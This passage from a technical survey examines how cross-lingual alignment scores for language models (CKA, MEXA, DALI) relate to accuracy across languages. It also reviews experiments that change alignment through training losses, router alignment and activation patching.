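Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA computes the dot products between all the tokens within each language and measures how similar the two sets are. A value of 1 means they are identical up to scale.

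Mitra and Kumar take their average CKA of 0.9997 as a sign that the languages converge almost completely and that English has no privileged place. But CKA can be close to 1 even for unrelated texts, because the formula above doesn't subtract the average vector first. If anisotropy makes all the rows of $X$ nearly equal to one vector and all the rows of $Y$ nearly equal to another, CKA is close to 1 whatever those vectors are.

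Subtracting the average might not solve this, because Mitra and Kumar required only three matching tokens per sentence pair. With so few tokens and thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are often nearly at right angles. If they also have similar lengths, the dot products are similar in both languages and CKA is again close to 1. CKA values for mismatched sentences would show how much of the 0.9997 comes from these effects.

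Another problem is that the tokens that appear in both sentences are likely to be names, numbers and punctuation marks. A token such as "2014" has the same input vector in English and French, so its hidden states may stay similar even if the model represents the translated words quite differently. This method therefore provides little evidence about whether "closes" and its French equivalent converge, and it is hardly usable for languages in different scripts.

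CKA with one row per sentence would not need shared tokens and could compare any two languages. However, it would bring back the problem of turning a sentence into one vector. It also couldn't show whether the shared layers are English, because CKA stays the same even if we rotate the vectors of only one language.

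## How well the score predicts performance across languages

A model that matches Swahili sentences to their English translations may also answer questions well in Swahili. If so, retrieval scores could help estimate performance in languages that have no comprehension or knowledge tests, since parallel sentences exist for far more languages than such tests do. Researchers check this by correlating a model's alignment score with its test accuracy across languages, and the correlation is often around 0.9. How much alignment itself contributes to accuracy is less clear, because a model is likely to do well on both measures in a language with plenty of training text.

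### Correlations across languages

Kargaran and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.90 between MEXA scores and performance on three multiple-choice tests, across nine models and two collections of parallel text. Belebele asks questions about short passages, m-MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and m-ARC tests school science. All three have four options per question. The table gives correlations averaged over the models. The MEXA scores in it use position-weighted sentence vectors and either the mean or the maximum over layers.

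| Test | Languages with FLORES text | FLORES, mean | FLORES, maximum | Bible, mean | Bible, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 116 | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| m-MMLU | 33 | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.821 |
| m-ARC | 31 | 0.939 | 0.886 | 0.902 | 0.835 |

The 0.90 is the average of the two "mean" columns.

MEXA's retrieval score predicted accuracy better than the raw cosine between translations. On Belebele, its correlation with accuracy was 0.93 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.84 in Llama 1 7B, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for the average cosine. Languages with high cosines between translations also tended to have high cosines between unrelated sentences, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 in the two models. A high cosine therefore often meant that a language's vectors were close to English vectors in general. Retrieval removes much of this effect by comparing the translation with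 other candidates.

Kargaran and colleagues suggest using the maximum score over layers for easy tests and the mean for hard ones. On Belebele, the easier test, models do fairly well even in some languages with little training text, where the mean score is close to zero. On m-ARC, the harder test, accuracy is low even in languages with a moderate amount of text, and the maximum overestimates performance.

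The evidence is stronger for the hard tests. With FLORES text, the mean gave the higher correlation in eight of nine models on m-ARC and seven of nine on m-MMLU. On Belebele, the maximum's correlation was only 0.01 higher on average, and it was higher in just four models. With Bible text, the maximum's advantage was 0.03, and its correlation was higher in seven models. Scores are lower on Bible verses, so the mean may reach its floor more often there.

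A good alignment score doesn't make up for weak performance in English. Llama 2 7B aligned other languages with English somewhat better than OLMo 1.7 did, but its English accuracy on Belebele was 0.48, compared with OLMo's 0.77. In other languages Llama 2 averaged 0.30 and OLMo 0.36. To estimate accuracy, Kargaran and colleagues therefore multiply the alignment score $\mu$ by the model's English accuracy $A$. For a language without test results, they propose the line

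$$\text{accuracy} \approx \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\mu A$$

The intercept is the accuracy of random guessing. But for a perfectly aligned language, with $\mu = 1$, the line predicts a higher accuracy than in English. For Llama 2 on Belebele it gives 0.61. A line from chance to the English accuracy would avoid this:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \tfrac{1}{4} + \mu\left(A - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

With maximum scores from FLORES, this second line predicts an average outside English of 0.31 for Llama 2 and 0.73 for Gemma 2, close to the true values of 0.30 and 0.71. For Llama 3 8B it predicts 0.65, but the true value is 0.55, even though the correlation in that model is 0.93. A correlation ignores any error that is the same for every language, so a score can rank languages well and still give predictions that are off by 0.10.

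### How much the choice of score matters

Al Ali and colleagues compared 27 alignment scores on 44 languages. Most of the scores combine a way of making sentence vectors with a way of comparing them, such as retrieval accuracy, average cosine or average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). They used the scores to predict accuracy on Belebele, with no English in the prompt, and on SIB-200. In SIB-200, the model sorts short texts into seven topics, and the instructions are in English. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among all the scores, and the correlation for ordinary retrieval with position-weighted vectors.

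| Model | SIB-200: lowest | Retrieval | Highest | Belebele: lowest | Retrieval | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.168 | 0.794 | 0.818 | 0.243 | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3 14B instruct | 0.161 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.423 | 0.906 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 0.203 | 0.588 | 0.709 | 0.242 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Gemma 3 12B instruct | 0.096 | 0.610 | 0.676 | 0.126 | 0.692 | 0.850 |
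| Ministral 3 14B base | 0.452 | 0.838 | 0.975 | 0.533 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

Ordinary retrieval's correlation with performance is never far below the best score's in Qwen3, but it is much lower in Gemma 3 than in the other two families. ANC had the highest correlation on Belebele in four of the six models: both versions of Qwen3, the instruct version of Gemma 3 and the base version of Ministral. The lowest correlations came from the tokenizer-based score, average cosines of last tokens, and a score that compares answers to the same question.

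Ministral's very high correlations may depend partly on one language, Amharic. The model scored only about 20 out of 100 on SIB-200 in Amharic, far below its usual level. If 43 languages have a correlation of 0.60, adding one that lies six standard deviations below the mean on both measures raises it to 0.78. Using rank correlations or leaving Amharic out would show how much it affects the result.

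Liu and Niehues ran a test closer to cross-lingual transfer in the strict sense. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on users' requests in five languages, then tested them in others. In both models, performance in a language after training correlated positively with how well the original model's middle layers matched that language's translations ($p < 0.01$). The paper gives the number of test languages as 25 in one place and 15 in another. In a two-sided test, $p < 0.01$ requires a correlation of at least 0.51 for 25 languages or 0.64 for 15.

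### Alignment on individual questions

Correlations across languages can't show whether alignment matters for a particular question. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore worked within a single language and compared the questions a model answered correctly in both that language and English with those it answered correctly only in English.

Their Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) uses multiple-choice questions with parallel versions. Take a passage about the museum with two possible continuations, "It closes early on Sundays" and "It closes late on Sundays". The model processes the passage with each continuation, in English and in Swahili, and the researcher takes the last token's hidden state each time. Let $u_i$ be the vector of the English passage with option $i$, and $v_i$ that of the Swahili version. DALI is 1 for this question if

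$$s(u_i, v_i) > s(u_i, v_j) \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

and 0 otherwise. The distractors are therefore near misses. The strict version also requires the translation to beat the other options in the same language:

$$s(u_i, v_i) > s(u_i, u_j) \quad \text{and} \quad s(u_i, v_i) > s(v_i, v_j)$$

DALI is easy to pass when a question has few options. If the cosines were independent random numbers, a question with two options would pass 25% of the time and one with four options 0.4% of the time. On XStoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings to a story, 92.9% of the Hindi questions passed DALI at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 64.9% passed the strict version. One story that passed DALI but not the strict version is about a medical student who fails a test by one point and keeps studying. The model chose the right ending in English and the wrong one in Hindi.

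Ravisankar and colleagues also used a question-level form of MEXA, in which each passage has to match its translation among all the passages in the test. They applied the three scores to seven languages on Belebele, two on XStoryCloze and two on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. They always used the layer with the highest overall alignment. Alignment in Llama 3.1 8B was higher for questions answered correctly in both languages in 30 of the 33 comparisons, and eight of the differences were statistically significant.

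The 30 positive results are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones would be, because the three scores use the same questions and the languages share the same English text. But many of the tests could detect only large differences. On Belebele, the model answered 723 questions correctly in English and got 148 of those wrong in Italian. If about half the questions pass a given score, the pass rates for those 148 and the other 575 would have to differ by nearly eight percentage points to reach significance. Even so, eight of the 33 tests were significant, well above the one or two that chance would produce on average. Ravisankar and colleagues found a similar pattern in Aya 23 8B and in the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B.

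Differences in the amount of training text between languages could explain the correlations across languages, but they can't explain the result of this comparison, because both groups of questions are in the same language.

Differences between questions could still explain the link between alignment and accuracy. A long or confusing passage might be harder to align and harder to answer, and a poor translation would harm both. Some of the correct English answers were probably also lucky guesses. If the model knew 74% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would guess about 59 correctly and reach its English accuracy of 80.3%. It would then get about 44 of those 59 wrong in Italian, which is 30% of the 148 questions it answered correctly in English but not in Italian. The model could not really answer these 44 questions in either language, so blaming transfer for the errors would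 be misleading. Comparing questions that the model answered with equal confidence in English would reduce this problem. Replacing the hidden states provides more direct evidence.

A score that separates questions within a language doesn't necessarily rank languages well. Al Ali and colleagues averaged a simplified DALI, which checks only the correct answer, over the questions in each language. Across languages, the correlation between this average and Belebele accuracy was 0.896 in the base version of Ministral but 0.126 in the instruct version of Gemma.

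### Training text as a common cause

More training text in a language could raise both alignment and accuracy without either affecting the other. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks and 63 languages, which they sorted into five classes by how much data is available for them. Average accuracy rose from 0.43 in the lowest class to 0.68 in the highest on tests of knowledge and understanding, and from 0.38 to 0.71 on tests of reasoning.

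The models also performed poorly on much the same languages. On Belebele, the agreement Uppadhyay and colleagues measured corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.65 between two models. A researcher could therefore predict much about one model's weak languages from another model's results, without any alignment score. MEXA's correlation of 0.90 on Belebele is higher, though it comes from different models and isn't a rank correlation. Testing both predictors on the same models would show how much the alignment score adds.

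A wide gap between well-supported and poorly supported languages can produce a high correlation between alignment and accuracy on its own. Suppose there are two equal groups of languages, and the two measures are unrelated within each group. If the groups' averages are six within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation over all the languages is 0.90. A reader could then use the score to identify a language's group, but not to predict differences in accuracy within that group.

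Even when the relation holds throughout, it looks weaker among similar languages. Suppose accuracy rises steadily with alignment, with the same amount of random error everywhere. If a subset of languages has only a fraction $k$ of the full spread in alignment, a correlation of $r$ over all languages becomes

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

A correlation of $r = 0.90$ falls to 0.72 when the spread of scores is half as wide and to 0.46 when it is a quarter as wide. Kargaran and colleagues avoided benchmarks with only about ten languages because these cover mostly well-supported languages, which would all get high MEXA scores. A narrower spread might also explain the weaker correlations in Gemma 3, which translated better than the other models that Al Ali and colleagues tested, but their data don't establish this.

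Uppadhyay and colleagues tried to separate alignment from its likely causes with a statistical model of every test result. In simplified form, the accuracy of model $m$ on benchmark $t$ in language $\ell$ is

$$y_{m,t,\ell} = \tau_t + u_m + \alpha_\ell + \beta a_{m,\ell} + \gamma^\top x_{m,\ell} + \text{interactions} + \text{noise}$$

The first three terms are the general effects of the benchmark, the model and the language. The term $a_{m,\ell}$ is the similarity between the model's representations of the language and of English, and $x_{m,\ell}$ contains the other features: the resource class, script, language family, three kinds of linguistic distance from English, and the number of tokens per word. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how accuracy changes with similarity when these features stay the same.

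An increase of one standard deviation in similarity to English was associated with 6.5 more points of accuracy on understanding tests (90% interval 5.1 to 7.9) and 9.4 more on reasoning tests (7.4 to 11.6). Resource class had a smaller effect on reasoning, 3.7 points, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Tokens per word had no clear overall effect, but its effect on reasoning varied widely across models. Similarity to English was also the most useful feature in a separate prediction method tested on held-out languages, which had errors of about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning.

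This makes it less likely that script, tokenization or broad differences in resources explain the whole correlation. But the result isn't directly about retrieval, because Uppadhyay and colleagues compared averaged middle-layer vectors using CKA, which doesn't check whether each translation is the nearest candidate.

The control for training text is also rough. Five classes can't capture how much Swahili a particular model was trained on, and most developers don't publish the amount. Suppose alignment and accuracy don't affect each other, and each equals the amount of training text plus an independent error with a fifth of that amount's variance. Their correlation is then 0.83. Controlling for a measure of training text whose error has half the variance of the true amount still leaves a correlation of about 0.6. A better test would use models with fully documented training data.

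Features of the languages alone, such as script and family, also accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on understanding and 92% on reasoning, without any measure of similarity or tokenization. Some of this may be because certain scripts and families have only one or two languages in the sample, so knowing them nearly identifies the language. An alignment score is most likely to help explain differences between two models on the same language, because script and family are the same for both.

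Errors in the data can also strengthen the correlation. GPT-3.5 translated m-ARC and most of m-MMLU, and it probably made more mistakes in languages with little text. FLORES also has faulty translations in some of these languages. Bad parallel sentences lower the alignment score and bad test questions lower accuracy, so both can understate the model's ability in the same languages.

Al Ali and colleagues measured alignment on FLORES, and they warn that their correlations may be inflated because both of their tests share its subject matter. Kargaran and colleagues' results suggest that shared text isn't the main cause of the correlations. In their results, FLORES scores correlated more strongly with m-MMLU, which has no connection to FLORES, than with Belebele. The comparison isn't exact because the two tests cover different languages.

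### Counting languages and choosing scores

A correlation over 116 languages is based on fewer than 116 independent observations. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, for example, are closely related and share much of their vocabulary, so a model that aligns one well will probably align the others. If all 116 languages were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 would run from 0.86 to 0.93. If they were only as informative as 20 independent languages, it would run from 0.76 to 0.96.

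The problem is worse when researchers count pairs of languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) gives an example. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar found a direction in the hidden states of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual decoder, that separates correct from incorrect verb agreement. Adding one language's direction while the model processed text in another strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences. The effect appeared weaker between less similar languages, with a correlation of −0.22.

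Each of the 17 languages appears in 32 of the 272 ordered pairs, so one unusual language can affect many of them. Rahbar therefore shuffled the language names and recalculated the correlation each time, which keeps each language's pairs together. This gave $p = 0.155$, compared with $p = 0.0006$ when the pairs were treated as independent, so the trend could easily be chance.

MEXA's correlations avoid this mistake because each language contributes one point. Studies of transfer between pairs of languages are more prone to it. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models four solved examples in one language and then a question in another, using 18 languages and seven tasks. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with the similarity of the two languages' last-layer vectors, measured with CKA, than with linguistic similarity. The strength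 of the correlation varied between tasks and models.

The language of the question may account for much of the relation between alignment and accuracy. Models are more accurate on questions in well-supported languages, and these languages may also align well with most others. Alignment between the language of the question and the language of the examples could then predict accuracy even if the language of the examples made no difference.

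Philippy and colleagues also report that languages with high accuracy as targets are poor sources of examples, with a correlation of −0.93, which shows how strong this effect might be. But a language's average as a source leaves out its own results as a target. If accuracy depended only on the target, English would have a low average as a source because its own high scores are missing, and the correlation would be close to −1. Comparing different source languages for the same target would be a fairer test of whether alignment helps.

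Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, as picking the best layer does. If all 27 scores that Al Ali and colleagues tested had a true correlation of 0.85 with accuracy and independent errors, the highest observed correlation across 44 languages would average about 0.92. The real scores overlap, so the bias is smaller, but the "highest" columns in the table are still somewhat optimistic. The figures for ordinary retrieval are less prone to this bias because they come from one fixed method. MEXA's method was chosen from four combinations of sentence vector and layer average, with overall correlations from 0.81 to 0.90. Choosing a method on some languages and testing it on unrelated ones would remove the bias.

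### Where the score is useful

The score's main advantage is that it can cover more languages than existing benchmarks. Belebele has 122 combinations of language and script, and m-MMLU and m-ARC have just over 30 each. Kargaran and colleagues computed scores for 203 combinations with FLORES and assembled Bible verses for 1,401, most of which have no comparable test.

The predictions are rough even when the correlation is high. If accuracy varies across languages with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.90 leaves a typical error of 6.5 points. When the predicted difference between two languages is 15 points, the predicted order is right about 95% of the time. When it is 5 points, that falls to about 71%. So the score can separate languages that a model handles well from those it barely handles, but it is a poor basis for ranking languages with similar scores.

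The score is least informative at the top of its range. At least 20 varieties, including French, Polish, Ukrainian and Occitan, have a perfect maximum score in Llama 3.1 8B, so the score can't rank them. A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model performs as well in a language as it does in English. French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish all have perfect scores, but when Ravisankar and colleagues tested the same model on Belebele, it was 7 to 11 points less accurate in these languages than in English. A larger retrieval pool or near-miss distractors might better separate languages that now have perfect scores.

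Languages without a test also tend to have the least text, so predictions for them often extend beyond the languages used to establish the correlation. A very low score is a reasonable warning that the model may not understand the language, though the parallel sentences need checking first. Even a small test is worth having for a decision about a particular language, because with 100 well-translated questions the standard error of the accuracy is about 5 percentage points, which is less than the typical error of a prediction from alignment.

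## What happens when alignment is changed

A correlation can't show whether a model answers better in Swahili because its Swahili vectors match its English ones. To test this, researchers have to change how closely the vectors match and see whether the answers change too. It is difficult to change only the alignment, because training on translations also affects other things, and a hidden state copied from an English run may contain the answer as well as the meaning of the question.

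### Training translations to match

Liu and Niehues added an alignment loss to ordinary fine-tuning. They averaged each sentence's hidden states at a middle layer, which in Llama 3 8B was layer 16 of 32. For a sentence $s$ with translation $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s,t) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(h_s, h_t)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v \in B} \exp\left(\cos(h_s, h_v)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $h_s$ is the averaged vector of $s$, and $B$ is a batch of 32 candidates that includes the translation. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the closest distractors count compared with the others. The loss falls when the translation moves closer to the sentence or the distractors move away. This is nearly the same as the retrieval test with a pool of 32, so training on it should improve retrieval. The more important question is whether the model also gets better at other tasks.

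The task was again slot filling, which means picking out details such as dates and places from users' requests. Training steps alternated between this task, in five well-supported languages, and the alignment loss, which used English sentences paired with Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili or Tagalog. There were only 264 pairs for Javanese and 371 for Swahili. Liu and Niehues then tested slot filling in 15 languages that had no task training, including the five from the alignment data. They averaged retrieval accuracy over all pairs of the 20 languages and over the even-numbered layers.

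| Model and training | Retrieval accuracy | F1, 15 new languages | F1, the 5 aligned languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, task only | 39.4% | 60.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, task and alignment | 73.2% | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, task only | 20.9% | 53.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, task and alignment | 20.5% | 55.3 | 46.5 |

Llama's transfer improved by only 1.5 points with a very large rise in retrieval, while Qwen's improved by 1.8 points with no rise. The Llama result alone would suggest that better alignment improves transfer, but the Qwen result does not fit that explanation.

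In both models, most of the gain was in the five aligned languages. Qwen's F1 rose from 27.0 to 36.5 in Welsh and from 23.5 to 30.4 in Swahili. The other ten languages gained an average of about 0.5 points in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen, and some scores fell, such as Azerbaijani's by 3.4 points in Qwen.

### Why Qwen could improve without better retrieval

Liu and Niehues suggest that Qwen started too low, with retrieval accuracy at 0% for many languages. Accuracy is a poor measure of progress at that level. If the translation of a Javanese sentence moved from 500th to 20th place among 997 candidates, R@1 would still be zero. The ranks would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only accuracy.

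Averaging could also hide an improvement. The 20 languages form 380 directions, and the alignment data covered only ten of them. If accuracy in those ten had risen by 20 points, the overall average would have risen by about half a point, which a small decline elsewhere could cancel. Averaging doesn't explain why the improvement spread so widely in Llama and not in Qwen. The layer-by-layer curves after alignment training might help explain the difference, but Liu and Niehues published them only for Llama.

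The training temperature also differed between Llama (0.1) and Qwen (1.5). A distractor with a cosine of 0.8 counts about 20 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 1.2 times as much at 1.5. Llama's training therefore concentrated on the closest distractors, which decide whether R@1 succeeds, while Qwen's pushed all of them away about equally.

But the temperature can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Niehues chose it based on machine translation results, and in that experiment the alignment loss raised Qwen's average retrieval from 38.8% to 75.6%. The conditions were easier, since the experiment covered only nine languages and some FLORES test sentences were also in the training data.

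The translation experiment also had the opposite result from the slot-filling one. Qwen's retrieval nearly doubled, but its translations hardly improved. Liu and Niehues measured quality with COMET, a trained model that scores translations. For languages without translation training, the average score stayed at 82.7 into English and 76.9 out of English. For languages with training, the average fell from 78.4 to 77.6, mostly because translation from English into Icelandic dropped from 52.0 to 46.5.

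Transfer in Llama also improved without a broad improvement in retrieval across the middle layers. Training on the task alone gave an F1 of 60.2 in the new languages. When Liu and Niehues applied the loss at the top layer, retrieval improved mainly at the final layer, yet F1 rose to 62.0, about the same as with the loss in the middle. With the loss at layer 8, retrieval improved little and F1 was 58.0, lower than with task training alone.

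The choice of languages mattered more. When the alignment data paired English with Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, F1 in the new languages was 60.4, almost the same as without alignment. The paper doesn't report a retrieval score for that run, but in a separate run without the task, the same four languages plus Swahili raised average retrieval to 80.2%, the paper's highest figure for the 20 slot-filling languages.

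Training on German–English pairs alone raised average retrieval over the 20 languages from 39.1% to 71.9%. Since German sentences can't teach a model what Swahili words mean, this training probably removed something that had been obscuring matches in every language, such as a dominant shared direction. If Llama's later layers could already ignore that direction, removing it would raise the retrieval score a lot without helping the model much.

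Alignment training may still help by bringing translations together. The F1 gains were largest in the aligned languages, as that account predicts. But average retrieval accuracy is a poor measure of whatever produced the gains, because F1 improved in one case without a rise in retrieval accuracy, and retrieval accuracy rose in another without an improvement in F1. The alternating steps may also help in other ways, for example by exposing the model to Welsh and Javanese text or by reducing overfitting to the task. Training on the same sentences with shuffled pairings would separate these effects, but Liu and Niehues don't report such a run. The differences in average F1 are also small enough that repeated runs might change them.

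### Aligning routers instead of hidden states

Bandarkar and colleagues think that averaged hidden states are the wrong target, because features that point in different directions can cancel out in the average. They worked with mixtures of experts and aligned the routing weights, which show how much a sentence uses each expert. If $\bar p_{\text{eng},l}$ and $\bar p_{\text{tgt},l}$ are the average routing weights at layer $l$ for an English sentence and its translation, the extra loss is

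$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\bar p_{\text{eng},l} \,\|\, \bar p_{\text{tgt},l}\right)$$

$M$ is a set of middle layers, and the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of weights are identical. This loss has no distractors. Only the translation's side receives updates, so training moves the other language's routing towards that of English.

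They trained four models on seven languages, with 200,000 parallel examples per language, and compared each with a model trained on the same target-language text without the routing loss. This is a better control than the task-only training in Liu and Niehues, since both versions learn to predict the same text. The routing loss gave a higher average score across several benchmarks in 13 of 14 model-language combinations and a tie in the other. The average gain was 0.9 points, and the largest was 2.1, for Qwen3 30B-A3B in Kyrgyz.

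On a smaller model, Marco-Nano, they also tried a loss on averaged hidden states, similar to the one in Liu and Niehues but without distractors:

| Training of Marco-Nano | Sinhala | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 26.1 | 37.4 |
| With the hidden-state loss | 26.3 | 36.9 |
| With the routing loss | 26.8 | 38.1 |

Bandarkar and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that alignment improves performance in other languages. The gains are consistent, and hidden states in Qwen3 also became more similar to the English ones. But the loss that acted directly on hidden states did less well, so the benefit may come more from using the same experts than from having similar vectors. Shuffled pairs would be a useful control too. The comparison also covers only one model and two languages, as Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge.

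### When alignment improves and transfer doesn't

The clearest negative results come from an encoder, XLM-R. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze trained it further on four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. They used three losses, separately and in every combination. One pulled the representations of translated sentences together and pushed those of other sentences apart, another did something similar for individual tokens, and the third was XLM-R's original task of predicting hidden words.

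They then trained each model on English examples of two tasks, tagging each word's part of speech and classifying a sentence's topic, and tested it in nine languages. They either updated the whole model or froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Without extra alignment training, updating the whole model gave 72% accuracy for tagging and 88% for classification, and freezing the encoder gave 63% and 72%. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The ranges cover the four language pairs, and the retrieval column is an average over them.

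| Extra training | Kazakh–English R@5 | Tagging, whole model | Tagging, frozen | Classification, whole model | Classification, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence loss | +6 | +1 to +2 | +1 to +4 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| Token loss | −67 | −3 to +1 | −9 to +1 | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |
| Hidden words | +4 | −2 to +2 | +6 to +10 | 0 to +1 | −4 to +2 |

When the whole model could change, the sentence loss made almost no difference to either task. The token loss ruined retrieval but lowered classification by only two to four points, presumably because the task training repaired much of the damage.

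With the encoder frozen, however, sentence alignment improved classification by 10 to 15 points, close to the result of training the whole model without alignment. Alignment therefore helped when the model couldn't otherwise adapt. For tagging, predicting hidden words in the same text helped more than aligning sentences did.

The paper explains the weak effects by comparing gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises a loss fastest, so training steps go the opposite way. If $g_a$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the alignment loss and the task loss, a small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss by

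$$L_t(\theta - \eta g_a) - L_t(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_t$$

Improving alignment has no immediate effect on the task when the two gradients are at right angles, and makes task performance worse when they point in opposing directions. For tagging, the cosines between the gradients ranged from −0.10 to 0.10, apart from one outlier of −0.78. For classification, they ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, and from 0.12 to 0.18 with the sentence loss alone.

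These numbers are consistent with the difference between the tasks but don't fully explain it. Random directions in a model with 270 million parameters would have cosines very close to zero, so 0.12 may reflect real agreement that adds up over thousands of steps. Yet classification with the whole model didn't improve. Veitsman and colleagues also measured the gradients after the task training. By then the task loss can't fall much further, and its gradient on a few batches may be mostly noise.

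It is uncertain how much of this applies to decoders, and the paper lists its reliance on a single encoder as a limitation. With the sentence loss alone, its retrieval gains were at most nine points at R@5 for any listed pair, so they were unlikely to improve accuracy much. XLM-R was also trained on the task last, which could undo the alignment, whereas Liu and Niehues kept both losses active.

A decoder study with a different design reaches a similar conclusion. Von Rad and colleagues raised alignment in the early and middle layers by changing only the tokenizer. To measure transfer, they compared each bilingual model with a model trained on one of its languages, after both had seen the same amount of text in that language:

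$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

$L$ is the error in predicting unseen text, measured in bits per byte so that results are comparable across tokenizers with longer or shorter tokens. A positive value means that the second language helped.

When the second language was English and the first was German, French, Arabic or Chinese, transfer averaged −0.19% with the 419-language tokenizer and −0.68% with the five-language one, so the error rose slightly with both. The differences between the four tokenizers could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.42$). With every tokenizer, French benefited most from English, German was roughly neutral, and Arabic and Chinese got worse.

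This is good evidence that more alignment in the early layers doesn't by itself help a model predict text. But layers 9 to 15 matched translations well with every tokenizer, so the experiment didn't test what happens when those layers go from poor alignment to good. Each language also had billions of tokens, so it had less to learn from English than a language with less data, such as Swahili, would have. Predicting text also differs from using knowledge across languages, and the better tokenizers did increase the sharing of factual knowledge. When the researchers disabled neurons that supported a fact in one language, recall in the other suffered more with these tokenizers.

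### Copying English states into failing runs

Activation patching changes a single run without changing the model's weights. Ravisankar and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and incorrectly in another language. They ran both versions, copied one hidden state from the English run into the same position and layer of the failing run, and let the remaining layers run. A question counted as corrected if the right letter scored higher than the others. All the prompts used the same Latin letters for the options, so the final positions corresponded even when the questions had different numbers of tokens.

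They tried copying the state of the last token of the prompt and, separately, that of the token before it. For the 148 failures in Italian on Belebele, copying the last token's state had little effect up to layer 15. The share of corrected answers rose sharply from layer 16 and reached nearly 100% at the final layer, which is trivial because replacing the final state gives the English output. With the token before the last, corrections jumped at layer 14 and fell steeply in the late layers. By then the last token's state already contains the relevant information from earlier positions, so changing the earlier token has less effect.

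A copied state might contain only the letter of the correct answer. To check, Ravisankar and colleagues copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. When they copied the second-to-last token's state at layer 14, the matching English state corrected 102 of the 148 answers (68.9%). For 61 of the 148 (41.2%), only the matching state worked. In French, answers corrected by a matching state also had higher confidence than those corrected by an unrelated one.

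For those 61 questions, the English state held information specific to the question, and the later layers could use it even though everything around it was Italian. Retrieval scores can't show this because they don't involve the later layers.

The patches don't establish Ravisankar and colleagues' further conclusion that misalignment in the middle layers is the main cause of the wrong answers. By the end of the prompt, the English run's state may already encode that the museum closes early. Copying that state would then correct the Italian answer whether the original error came from a misaligned representation or from misinterpretation of a word in the passage. The copied state could also transfer a correct answer that the English run had only guessed. A useful control would copy states from a reworded Italian question that the model answered correctly. If those worked equally well, the failing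 run would have lacked the right content, and closeness to English would matter less.

The layer where translations match best in retrieval is also evidently not always the layer where a copied state can correct an answer. In Italian, the question-level alignment scores peaked at layers 9 and 12, where copying a state had little effect. These results are compatible because the scores used the end of a passage or of a passage with an answer option, while the patches used the end of a full prompt with a question.

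One Hindi question, a story about a medical student, passes DALI, the question-level score, but not its strict version. If poor alignment in the middle layers caused the error on this question, an English state from those layers should have corrected it. Only the last token's English state at layer 30 did, and by that layer the English answer was almost decided. A proper test of whether poor alignment causes errors would compare the share of corrections between aligned and misaligned questions.

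### Changing the meaning and keeping the language

A patch replaces the whole hidden state, including its information about language. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, try to replace only the part that carries meaning. They warn that indiscriminately aligning the hidden states of translations can destroy features the model needs to answer in the right language.

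The method first fits a transformation that removes from each token's hidden state whatever would let a linear classifier identify the language. The removed part is the language component, and the remainder is treated as language-agnostic. For each token of a Japanese question, the method then takes a weighted average of the remainders of the best-matching English tokens and adds the Japanese component back. Tokens without a clear match keep most of their original state. For example, the particles "wa" and "ga" in "Watashi wa inu ga suki desu" ("I like dogs") have no English counterpart.

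Yamamoto and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Inserting the new states at one layer during inference raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points, and the answers stayed in the language of the question. But like patching, the method needs an English version of the input, so some of the gain may come from giving the model an easier text.

They then trained the models to produce such states themselves, which requires translations only during training. The trained models beat earlier alignment methods in 11 of 18 combinations of model, task and language group, but the gains were smaller than from inserting the states directly. So a good target for alignment exists, at least when an English translation is available, but the trained models only partly reach it.

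### Changing the language and keeping the meaning

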